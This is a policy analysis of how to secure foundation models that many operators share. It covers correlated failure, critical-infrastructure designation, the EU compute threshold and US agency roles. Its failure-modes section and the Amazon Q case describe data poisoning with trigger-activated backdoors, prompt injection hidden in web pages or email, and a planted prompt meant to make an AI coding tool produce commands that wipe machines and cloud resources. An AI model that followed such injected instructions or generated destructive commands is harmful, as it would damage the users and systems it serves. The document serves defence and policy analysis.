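# Designing institutions to secure AI foundation models that many depend on

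## What a shared foundation model is and how its security fails

A foundation model is a large AI model that is trained once and then used as the base for many different products and services. The company or laboratory that trains it is the developer. Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. A bank, hospital or software firm that builds a service on someone else's model is an operator. When many operators build on one model that none of them controls, the model is a shared dependency, and its failure affects them all at once.

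According to *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper by ARI, a US advocacy group that wants the government to treat AI as critical infrastructure, a handful of companies build the foundation models that other sectors rely on, and their training data overlap substantially. The paper also cites surveys finding that 64% of US federal employees used AI applications daily or several times a week in 2024, and that 51% of professional programmers used AI tools every day in 2025. The surveys count AI tools of every sort, so they show how common regular AI use is but do not identify the underlying model, which is often unknown even to the operator.

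### From the developer to the public

For example, a patient might ask the AI assistant on a hospital's website to move an appointment. The hospital bought the assistant from a software vendor, whose program adds its own instructions to the patient's message and sends both to a cloud company's data centre. There, a copy of a foundation model produces the reply. A developer, perhaps in another country, trained that model. Each party has a contract with the next one in the chain but usually with nobody further along, so the hospital may not know whose model it uses and the developer may not know that the hospital exists. Each party also adds something that can go wrong: the developer's safeguards, the cloud company's access controls, the vendor's links to other software and the hospital's patient records.

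What any of them can do about an attack depends on where the weights are. A hosted model stays on the computers of the developer or a cloud company, and users reach it over a network. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights for anyone to download and run. Contracts vary, especially where a cloud company runs the model, but powers are usually divided like this.

| Arrangement | Who can see an attack | Who can fix the model | Who can switch it off |
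|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hosts the model | The developer, across all customers; each operator sees only its own traffic | The developer, for everyone at once | The developer, for one customer or for all |
| Cloud company runs a copy | Mainly the cloud company; the developer sees what the contract lets through | The developer prepares a new version and the cloud company installs it | The cloud company directly; the developer through its contract |
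| Open weights | Each operator, on its own machines; nobody sees the whole | Anyone, for their own copy; the developer can only publish a new version | Each operator, for its own copy; nobody for all |

Central control of a model can help both defenders and attackers. A developer that hosts its own model can notice the same strange request arriving at forty customers and change the model for all of them overnight. An intruder with the developer's credentials could break the model for all forty just as quickly. Publishing the weights removes this central control, so the developer can't realistically recall a bad model. An operator with its own copy can keep its service running when the developer's network goes down, but it also keeps every flaw in that copy until it updates.

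### The main failures

Someone who steals a model's weights has a working copy outside the developer's control. The services built on the original keep running, so their operators may not notice the theft. The thief can strip the safeguards from the copy and spend as long as they like searching it for flaws that the original shares. ARI cites a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND that identified 38 distinct ways to attempt such a theft.

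Distillation can partly copy a model without a break-in. The copier sends a hosted model a very large number of queries and trains another model on the answers until it imitates the first. In April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy warned federal agencies of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill leading US systems.

Both of those hurt the developer first, but poisoning can hurt the operators directly. An attacker plants material in the training data so that the model learns something its developer never intended. If the bad behaviour appears only when a particular trigger is in the input, the model has a backdoor, and ordinary testing may never activate it. ARI points out that a generative model's output varies with context and between runs, so it is hard to tell from the model's behaviour that anything has degraded it.

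A model flaw is a weakness in the model or its safeguards that lets someone make the model behave against the intent of its developer or operator, even if no one has tampered with the model. One common form is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the model follows them as if its user had written them. Products that share a model can share the flaw, even if they carry different brands.

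Tampering can also happen during distribution, in a download, a plug-in or an update. And a service can stop because of a technical fault, a decision by the developer, a government order or physical force. ARI reports that Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers install as an extension in Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor. Someone claiming responsibility for the attack told the news site 404 Media that they had submitted a change to the extension's public code on 13 July 2025 and that it went out in the official release of 17 July, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). According to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS,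 the intruder added code to the project using an access token with wider permissions than it needed, and the release process then shipped that code automatically.

JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) reports that the planted code was meant to prompt Amazon's AI tool to produce commands that would wipe the user's machine and cloud resources. A syntax error stopped it from running. AWS found no harm to customers, withdrew the release and issued a clean one. But the inactive code stayed in copies that were already installed until users updated them, which AWS had to ask them to do.

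ARI reports that the compromised extension had 964,000 installations. According to SC Media, this often-repeated figure includes every installation since the extension's launch, so the number of people who received the bad version in those few days is unknown and presumably smaller. The figure is still a fair measure of how widely one release could spread.

The intruder changed the software around the model but left the model itself unaltered, relying on it to write the destructive commands, so perfect protection of the weights would have made no difference. This surrounding software can also be a shared dependency. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) concerns a component used by the Amazon Q plug-ins for four code editors. A flaw in that component could let commands run automatically once a user opened, and agreed to trust, a malicious project.

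### The arithmetic of correlated failure

This example uses invented numbers to compare four arrangements. A thousand operators each face a 1% chance per year of a serious security failure. In the last arrangement, the two models' failures have a correlation of 0.1, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide.

| Arrangement | Expected failures per year | Standard deviation | Chance that anyone fails | Chance that all fail |
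|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent risks | 10 | 3 | over 99.99% | effectively zero |
| One model for all | 10 | 99 | 1% | 1% |
| Two independent models, 500 users each | 10 | 70 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two models, correlation 0.1 | 10 | 74 | 1.89% | 0.11% |

The average is ten failures a year in every case, so it is a poor guide to how the risks differ. With independent risks, about ten operators fail each year and everyone learns from them. With one shared model, 99 years in 100 pass with no failures, and in the remaining year a thousand operators fail together. An official who judged by the record would usually conclude that the shared model was safer.

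Suppose each model fails with probability *p* = 1%. Compared with relying on one model, splitting the users between two independent models makes it about twice as likely that some users are affected by a failure, but a hundred times less likely that all of them are. Even a small correlation between the failures greatly reduces that benefit. If the correlation is *ρ*, both models fail with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). A correlation of 0.1 therefore makes total failure about eleven times as likely as it would be under independence, and a correlation of 0.5 makes it about fifty times as likely.

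Economists and computer scientists call reliance on a shared model algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised it in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result: a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker separately and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. Similarly, in security, an operator that picks the most popular model may be choosing sensibly for itself, but nobody charges it for the common risk its choice adds.

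### Whether different models fail together

Nobody has measured *ρ* for security failures, but researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often the wrong answers matched. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An operator that picks its backup from the top of the rankings may therefore get a model that tends to repeat its main model's mistakes.

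Some of that overlap may come from questions with one tempting wrong answer. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks, using the other models' wrong answers as the baseline for each pair. They also measured how similar the models' raw text was by testing how much a compression program could use one model's output to shorten another's. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and about half that, 0.086, among the least similar, which is still above chance. The relationship between textual difference and shared failure is modest, with a rank correlation of −0.216 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

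Knowing who made each model is a poor substitute for such a measurement. In the fact-checking experiment in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the larger of two Qwen models made errors more like those of a Gemma model, from a different developer, than those of the smaller Qwen model. That is a tiny sample, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives reasons to expect the pattern: vendors train on overlapping public text, derive models from common bases and evaluate them with the same test suites.

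Higher figures exist but deserve less weight. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a mean correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions. But the method inflates the correlation. It subtracts the same outcome from every model's forecast on a question, so two models that answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. All three models are also old now.

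Programming offers a more direct test of the remedy, because engineers have long tried writing several versions of the same program and letting the majority decide. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with twelve models and 224 problems. Votes among three versions achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and votes among five achieved 44%. When all the versions came from one model, the share fell below 30%. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs than on ordinary ones, which is discouraging because an attacker would look there.

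*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion from similar facts. The study ran 48 programs, written by five coding-agent systems to one missile-defence specification, on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting among three programs still cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131. The benefit was largest in the worst case, where the worst trio failed on 419 inputs and the worst single program on 10,469.

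Evidence on deliberate attacks is thinner. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report a month-long contest in which participants aimed 1.8 million prompt injections at agents built on 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Attacks designed for one model transferred to others at high rates, which the researchers read as a sign of shared weaknesses and a risk of correlated failure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes another contest, whose organisers warn that transfer may be overstated because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. A real attacker would adapt too, so this bias may matter less than it would in a laboratory measurement.

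The value of a second model therefore depends on the type of failure. There is no particular reason to expect theft, a tampered update or an outage at one developer to coincide with trouble at another, unless both models run in the same cloud. For these failures, a second supplier may provide most of the benefit calculated by assuming that failures are independent. Flaws and poisoned public data are more likely to affect both models, because the models learned from much the same material. If security flaws overlap as coding errors do, which nobody has shown, a government should count on less than half of the calculated benefit.

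### A private owner and many governments

Institutions to secure shared models are hard to design for two reasons. First, the owner of a shared model is usually a private company that decides how much to spend on protection but bears only part of the loss when protection fails. Second, the owner may be outmatched by its attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts, argues that the few private laboratories developing AI face threats from states that no single company can handle alone. Several of its authors disclose that they work for a firm that sells security services to those laboratories, but the point does not depend on their business.

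A shared model's users live under many governments. The host state, which has legal authority over the developer, can inspect the company and order it to fix a model or cut off access. A dependent state, whose hospitals and banks rely on a model developed under another country's authority, may have no power to do any of these things, even though its citizens bear the consequences.

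## Deciding which models and companies to protect

A critical designation is an official decision that a sector, company or service is so important that special duties or support apply to it. A government that wants to use one for AI must first choose what to designate.

| What goes on the list | What this catches | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| A sector | Every part of an industry, including obscure suppliers | It treats a start-up with ten customers like the developer behind half the country's hospitals |
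| A company | The owner who can fix a model, across everything it sells | It does little for an open-weight model that the company no longer controls |
| A model | The exact component that operators share | It goes out of date when the developer releases a replacement |
| A function, such as clearing payments | The service the government wants to keep running, whatever technology it uses | Somebody still has to work out which models each function needs |

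According to the US Congressional Research Service's March 2026 briefing *Critical Infrastructure*, federal programmes already combine asset-based and function-based approaches. For AI, a sensible combination would start with the functions, identify the models they depend on, and then place duties on the companies that control those models. This is slower than declaring a whole sector critical, but every entry on the list would have a stated reason for inclusion.

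### The US tests

Under the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001, a system or asset is critical infrastructure if the country relies on it so heavily that losing it would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, public health or safety, or a combination of these. The definition doesn't mention sectors. Presidential policy designates 16 of them, including energy, water and information technology.

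DHS (2021), a report to the president from the Department of Homeland Security and its cyber agency CISA, sets out five questions for judging a proposed sector. ARI condenses them into four tests:

1. The sector is a coherent collection of assets, systems or networks that provides common functions to the economy, government or society.
2. Disrupting it would have debilitating effects on security, the economy, public health or safety.
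3. Existing rules and institutions do not adequately manage its risks.
4. It would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

The fourth test is easier to pass in this version than in the original. Under the original, the main organisations in the sector must *need* a partnership beyond the ones they already have, whereas almost any industry could show some benefit from one. DHS says a sector that passes every question should go forward for designation, but warns that the questions are not a "fixed algorithm" and may lead to several alternatives.

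### The case for an AI sector

ARI, whose full name is Americans for Responsible Innovation, applied the tests in August 2026 and concluded that the president must designate AI. Its proposed sector takes in organisations, facilities, technologies and industries whose primary purpose is to develop, train, deploy and operate AI systems. It has four parts:

- model development and software, including model weights and evaluation systems;
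- computing infrastructure, such as specialised data centres;
- hardware design and manufacturing, including chip factories;
- the platforms that deliver models to customers.

Grouping all four parts in one sector makes some sense because they contribute to one service. But a chip factory and a model developer have very different security problems, and ARI also includes the cables that connect AI data centres and the power generation on their sites. A body set up to stop the theft of model weights would soon have to deal with electricity supply as well. The phrase "primary purpose" is also a problem because Amazon's main business is not AI, so the definition can cover Amazon only through particular facilities. A sector made up of only the first and last parts would be easier to justify, and it would still cover theft, poisoning, model flaws and tampered updates.

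On the second test, ARI offers plenty of evidence that people use AI, but rather less about what would stop without it. Some of its examples aren't about foundation models. Banks have used AI to detect fraud for more than a decade, and grid companies have long used machine learning on sensor data. Those systems would keep running if every chatbot failed. ARI also cites, in a footnote, a 2025 MIT study in which 40% of the surveyed corporations had deployed general tools such as ChatGPT, but only 5% had brought enterprise-grade generative AI into production.

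The military evidence is stronger. ARI reports that in 2026 the Pentagon made Palantir's AI system, the Maven Smart System, an official programme meant for eventual use across its command systems. On the civilian side, *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes AI as rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure. That shift is probably still under way. The test is whether a disruption *could* be debilitating, so a government needn't wait for one before acting. But it does need to know which services would fail, and ARI's survey figures don't show that.

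ARI does better on the other two tests. It argues that no federal authority governs AI's risks on a scale that matches the country's use of AI, and that a company's own protection covers only that company. Developers also have a reason to coordinate, because attacks built for one model often worked on others in the contests described earlier, so a warning from one developer is useful to its rivals.

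### Space, the bioeconomy and the existing sectors

DHS had earlier recommended evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy (industries based on biological materials and processes) as possible new sectors. Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update* (2024) reports that President Biden's April 2024 memorandum, NSM-22, kept the existing 16 sectors and added neither. Officials quoted by ARI said that space was already so ingrained in "many different sectors" that a separate one did not "make sense", and that the bioeconomy's risks "were not unique enough".

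ARI argues that AI qualifies for designation where space and the bioeconomy did not, because AI has no adequate regulator and faces unusual threats such as data poisoning and the theft of weights. This answers the objection to the bioeconomy fairly well, but not the objection to space. The officials' stated reason for refusing space was that it runs through many other sectors, and ARI's main argument for designating AI is that AI does too. ARI attributes the refusal to existing regulation, which would make space easier to distinguish from AI, but the officials don't give that reason in the remarks quoted. A president who accepted the 2024 reasoning could therefore cite ARI's own evidence of AI's reach across sectors to turn AI down.

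An alternative is to use existing critical infrastructure sectors. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026), Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects frontier models (the most capable ones) to be included eventually, either in a new sector or in an existing one such as information technology. Montgomery (2026), a retired admiral testifying to a House subcommittee, treated data centres as part of the communications and information technology sectors.

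GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, thinks the data centres and communications networks behind AI are probably critical, but sees AI itself as something derived from them. He also wants to shift the focus from whole sectors to "crown jewels", the particular systems whose loss would do the most damage.

The crown-jewels idea suits shared models well, since only a few of them matter this much. The argument that AI is merely derived from infrastructure is weaker. A gas-fired power station depends on a pipeline, but it is still critical itself. Protecting the infrastructure is also not enough, because a data centre can work perfectly while it serves a poisoned model to every customer.

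Putting developers into the information technology sector would be quick, but it wouldn't by itself give that sector's officials any expertise in model weights or backdoors. DHS mentions subsectors as well as new sectors, and an AI subsector with its own specialist staff looks like a reasonable compromise. It would avoid much of the argument over which sector is responsible for chips and power stations.

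No decision to create an AI sector had come to light by early December 2026. The government could hardly create one quietly, because it must publish any change to the sector list in the Federal Register, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Title 6, Domestic Security*. ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G* (2026) reports that CISA's October strategy lists AI as a technology to assess, deploy and secure.

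Adding a single company to an existing sector may attract less notice. In July 2026 DHS introduced ANCHOR-CI, a framework of councils in which government and industry discuss threats. Hayden told CyberScoop that it lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. AFCEA, an association for defence communications and electronics, reports that the councils can include organisations from emerging industries. CyberScoop reported separately that key meetings will be exempt from public transparency laws. A developer could therefore gain some of the benefits of designation without public debate about whether it should.

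### What designation brings

Designation gives a sector a lead agency, which is responsible for coordinating its security. By law, this agency assesses the sector's risks, serves as its daily contact with the federal government, helps it exchange threat information and supports it during incidents. According to CyberScoop, designation gives the sector access to other federal services, often free, including incident response, security software and threat intelligence. ARI also expects designation to bring incident-reporting requirements and a list of "systemically important entities" within the sector that would get priority for help.

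The free software probably matters little to a developer worth many billions of dollars. Intelligence about foreign state attackers matters more, because no company can collect it alone.

Designation does not, however, give the lead agency a general power to make a developer improve its security; the agency's statutory duty is to recommend measures. DHS left the power to require action from the most important owners for the government to evaluate and perhaps add later, and ARI separately asks Congress to let the executive set security baselines. Designation also does not create a backup model or bring a foreign developer under the host country's law.

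Designation's practical value also depends on the institutions behind it. Bob Kolasky, who once ran CISA's risk management centre and co-wrote *Load-Bearing*, told CyberScoop that he expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to be designated eventually. But he also said that the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how they function. A developer that joins a badly run sector might have more meetings to attend but get little practical benefit.

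### The EU's compute threshold

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users.

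Classification legally requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. In this respect the EU's list does more than a US sector designation would.

A common approximation for training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters (the individual weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, the figure is 3.6 × 10²⁵, well above it.

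Training compute is a convenient criterion because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a regulator can check it against hardware records. Models trained with more compute are also usually more capable, although the capability a given amount of compute produces keeps changing as methods improve.

Training compute is a poor measure of dependence. Operators often choose a smaller model because it is cheaper and faster, so the model with the most users may have needed less compute than its rivals. Dependence also changes after training, since a model can gain ten thousand operators in a year, or lose them all, while its training compute stays the same.

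Annex XIII also has a criterion that is closer to a dependency test. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This is useful, but it counts a florist and a hospital equally, and a software vendor that supplies 300 hospitals may appear as one business user. Compute is still a reasonable choice for the Act, which is largely concerned with what a very capable model might do, but a government worried about a shared dependency also has to consider what would happen if the model stopped or went wrong.

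### Ranking models by dependence

Here is an invented example of such a ranking. Suppose a hosted model suddenly becomes unusable. Some of its critical operators have an acceptable substitute and switch to it after *T* days. The others have to wait *R* days for the original to return. If *N* critical operators use the model and a share *s* of them have a substitute, the total disruption in operator-days is

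*N* × [*sT* + (1 − *s*)*R*].

The table assumes that restoring any of the models takes 90 days.

| Model | Training compute | Critical operators (*N*) | Days to switch (*T*) | Share with a substitute (*s*) | Operator-days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the most capable | 3 × 10²⁶ | 40 | 10 | 50% | 2,000 |
| B: cheap and general | 8 × 10²⁴ | 600 | 30 | 80% | 25,200 |
| C: adapted to medical records | 2 × 10²⁵ | 200 | 60 | 30% | 16,200 |

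Model B ranks first, with more than twelve times the disruption of model A, even though most of B's operators have a substitute and its training compute is under the EU's threshold. Model C has a third as many operators as B but ranks a fairly close second, because its operators find it so hard to leave. If restoration took longer than 540 days, C would overtake B.

The share with a substitute, *s*, is the number most likely to be wrong. One hospital can easily move to another model in normal conditions, but if B failed, 480 operators would try to move at once, and the alternative supplier might not have enough computing capacity for them. If only 40% could switch, B's total would rise to 39,600. The substitute might also have the flaw that made B fail, so a careful government would estimate *s* separately for an outage and for a model flaw.

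The formula counts a day without ambulance dispatch the same as a day without a bank's chat assistant, so a real ranking would weight operators by the function they perform. It also assumes that everyone notices the failure, but a poisoned model might give bad answers for months before anyone notices.

Protecting against theft requires a different ranking. A thief who wants the most powerful system would choose model A, however few hospitals use it. A government should therefore keep two lists, one of models whose failure would hurt many critical services and one of models whose weights would be especially dangerous if stolen. Some models will be on both. A single score would tend to hide why a model needs protection, and therefore what kind.

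### Finding out who depends on what

The arithmetic is easy compared with getting the numbers, because each party in the chain from developer to public usually knows only its neighbours.

A government could start with the operators it already regulates as critical and ask each of them which important services use AI, who supplies it, what would happen if it stopped, and how long switching took when they last tried it. Many will not know which model they use. The government will then have to ask the vendor, and will need either a legal power to demand an answer or a purchasing rule that makes disclosure a condition of public contracts. Banks in the EU already have to keep similar registers of their technology suppliers.

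Developers and cloud companies can supply records for the other end of the chain, listing their direct customers and how much traffic each one sends. Officials then match the two sets of records. Suppose one vendor supplies 120 hospitals and another supplies 150, both using the same model, and 40 hospitals buy from both. Then 230 hospitals depend on the model, because adding the customer lists would count those 40 twice. Officials should also contact the 40 hospitals, which may believe that their second vendor is a backup even though both vendors rely on the same model.

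Some products complicate the matching by sending each request to whichever of several models is cheapest at the time. Their vendors would have to report the share of critical work that goes to each model and whether the other models could take over all of that share. Open-weight models are even harder to match because there is no complete customer list, and a download doesn't show that anyone uses the model. The government has to rely on operators and vendors to declare their copies, perhaps with software scans as a check.

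Officials can use outages to test the finished map with little effort. When a model goes down, they can compare the services that fail with those that should fail according to the map. They can also run this test as a planned exercise if an operator agrees to disconnect a model for an hour.

A good map would also help attackers choose targets. Operators will hesitate to contribute unless the government limits access to the map and protects it from disclosure. The government could publish totals by sector and keep operators' names and weak points confidential.

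The United States does not yet seem close to having such a map for AI. GAO, the audit office of Congress, had recommended better assessments of AI risk in each sector. The department replied that sector assessments had to wait for a review of NSM-22, and as of July 2026 it expected to complete the recommendation by 31 March 2027. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a cross-sector government body to deal with dependencies. Private companies have started their own forum, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which promises in a press release to help members understand critical dependencies (*Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*, Business News This Week). The forum had nearly 50 leading companies before its latest expansion and could be a useful place to begin, but it is unlikely to find a small vendor that supplies hundreds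 of rural clinics.

### Lists that are too long or too old

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argues that US policy already lets officials classify nearly anything as critical infrastructure, and that the framework is unfit for regulating AI. The first criticism is worth heeding even if one rejects the second. If a list is too broad, the lead agency can't say which member it would help first when two need help at once. Entries accumulate and nobody removes them. Small companies fill in forms while the few models that matter get no extra attention. Andersen's shift towards crown jewels suggests that CISA finds whole sectors too broad to manage.

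Signs that a list is out of date include entries for models that operators have abandoned, and outages that stop important services because they depend on an unlisted model. The US has been slow to update its infrastructure plans. In 2021 it was still using a national plan from 2013, and Route Fifty's *Lawmaker proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats rise* (2026) describes a bill to make CISA update sector plans that had long been out of date.

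A developer can replace its main model several times in ten years, while a water system may change little. Officials could list "the current model behind this service, and any successor" so that they would not need a new decision for every release. Each entry could also expire after a year unless officials renew it using fresh dependency data, and they could review it sooner if many operators switch to another model.

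## Choosing a lead agency

After a government lists its critical models, it has to make someone accountable for them. This is usually a lead agency, which US policy calls a Sector Risk Management Agency. Choosing one is hard for shared models because the people who can test a model, those who know which foreign services want to steal it, and those who can reach every hospital and bank usually work in different departments.

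### What the agency needs

- Legal authority to demand information from a developer and, as a last resort, order a fix.
- Technical staff who can test a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's results.
- Access to unreleased models, because a flaw is much easier to fix before thousands of operators have built on it.
- Classified intelligence about the foreign states that might try to steal model weights.
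- Developers' trust, so that an engineer who notices something odd on a Sunday calls the agency that day.
- Independence from political direction, so that a warning about a company the government likes goes out as fast as a warning about one it dislikes.
- Reach across sectors, so that power companies, banks and clinics get the same warning at the same time.

Some of these conflict. A body that can fine developers will probably learn less from their engineers. An intelligence service may know who is trying to steal the weights but be unable to tell the hospitals that depend on the model. Officials who get early access as a favour also have a reason to soften their public criticism of the company, which can withdraw that access.

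No agency is likely to have all seven, but the lead agency can get some of them from other organizations. A laboratory can supply test results under a written agreement, and a spy agency can supply intelligence. Independence is much harder to get this way, and the power to give developers orders usually has to come from a legislature.

### Three ways to organise it

Suppose a tester finds a backdoor in a hosted model that 300 hospitals use.

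If a single lead agency does everything, the tester, the lawyers and the staff who deal with hospitals all work for one director. When a tester finds a problem, the director can call the developer and the hospitals that afternoon, and is clearly responsible if nobody does. But the agency must recruit scarce AI specialists on government pay, and a budget cut or a bad director weakens testing, warning and response together.

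A lead agency can split the work with a technical institute. The institute tests models and keeps the developers' secrets, while the lead agency warns operators and manages the emergency. Scientists may prefer to work at an institute, and developers may be franker with testers who can't punish them. The arrangement is weakest when the institute has to pass its findings to the lead agency. The institute's agreement with the developer may forbid it from telling anyone else about a backdoor, or nobody at the lead agency may understand the report. The two bodies need to agree beforehand which findings the institute must pass on and within how many hours. The handover isn't working if the lead agency keeps learning about serious flaws from the news.

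A coordinator in the head of government's office can call any department and quickly settle disputes between departments. But such offices are small, and this one would have no laboratory to examine the backdoor and no duty desk for hospitals to call. The coordinator would also work for a politician who may have recently announced a partnership with the developer, and coordinators tend to leave when the politician does. A typical sign of failure is that the office keeps producing strategies and holding meetings while nobody can say who tests the models.

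For shared models, a pair of lead agencies looks best, with a coordinator above them only to settle disputes. A single agency would be simpler, but few governments could staff one.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The United States has not clearly chosen any of these forms. President Trump's June order on AI and cybersecurity followed an argument within his administration over how much the government should test models before release. He dropped a planned signing in late May, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. The lobbying firm BGR compared the drafts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and highlighted two changes: the maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, and the Commerce Secretary joined the list of officials to consult.

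The signed text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, assigns the main tasks to five officials or groups. The NSA in the table is the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying and code-breaking agency. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department.

| Who | Task under the order |
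|---|---|
| Treasury Secretary | Form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches |
| CISA, for the Homeland Security Secretary | Issue binding directives and guidance to defend civilian federal systems, and help operators such as rural hospitals get security tools |
| Treasury, the NSA and CISA together | Develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary scheme for early government access |
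| Director of the NSA | Decide which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials |
| Commerce Secretary, through NIST | Advise on the test and the scheme |

Under the voluntary scheme, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners". The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public launch, although Business Standard describes them as the 30 days before public release. The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly rules out using this section to create mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

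The order leaves a large gap for shared models because it covers attacks on models much less than the harm models could do to other people's computers. Its opening section lists protecting American intellectual property from theft as a national aim, but none of the tasks that follow makes an agency responsible for securing developers' weights or finding poisoned training data. The clearinghouse deals with software vulnerabilities, and the order doesn't settle whether a model flaw counts as one.

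The government finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models by the August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). The framework excludes open-weight models, according to *Tim Kosiba* (ExecutiveGov, 2026). That exclusion matters because a test before release is the last chance to stop a bad open-weight model.

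The scheme may also be less voluntary than it looks. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), a legal commentary, predicted that refusing to take part could bring security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation. Six months later, VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported for Axios that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He names none of those models, so it is hard to judge how often this happens or why the companies complied.

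VandeHei's account of one case shows the limits of informal pressure. At least three developers told the NSA and CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing and standards centre, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the research. The administration asked the companies to pause it, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. A lead agency with legal authority could at least have required each company to say whether it had paused.

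A second problem with unpublished pressure is that a company can't appeal against a rule it hasn't seen. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warning that government involvement in choosing early users could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict, having sued after the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk.

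### The US candidates

The US government will probably have to choose an existing body as the lead agency. The White House's national AI framework of March 2026 rules out a new federal agency dedicated to regulating AI, according to the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*.

ARI wants CISA to lead its proposed AI sector. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote its report, told CyberScoop that there are other options, but that CISA has the right statutory mission, already manages eight sectors and has experience with security problems that span industries. This is a good argument because reach takes the longest to build of the seven needs, and CISA already has contacts at water companies, for example.

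CISA's main weakness is its staffing. It lost about a third of its workforce, roughly a thousand people, in 2025 and had an acting director in 2026. It has never specialized in testing AI models, and its binding directives apply to civilian federal agencies, so it can't use them on developers. If CISA were named lead agency while this short of staff, other bodies might end up doing the work.

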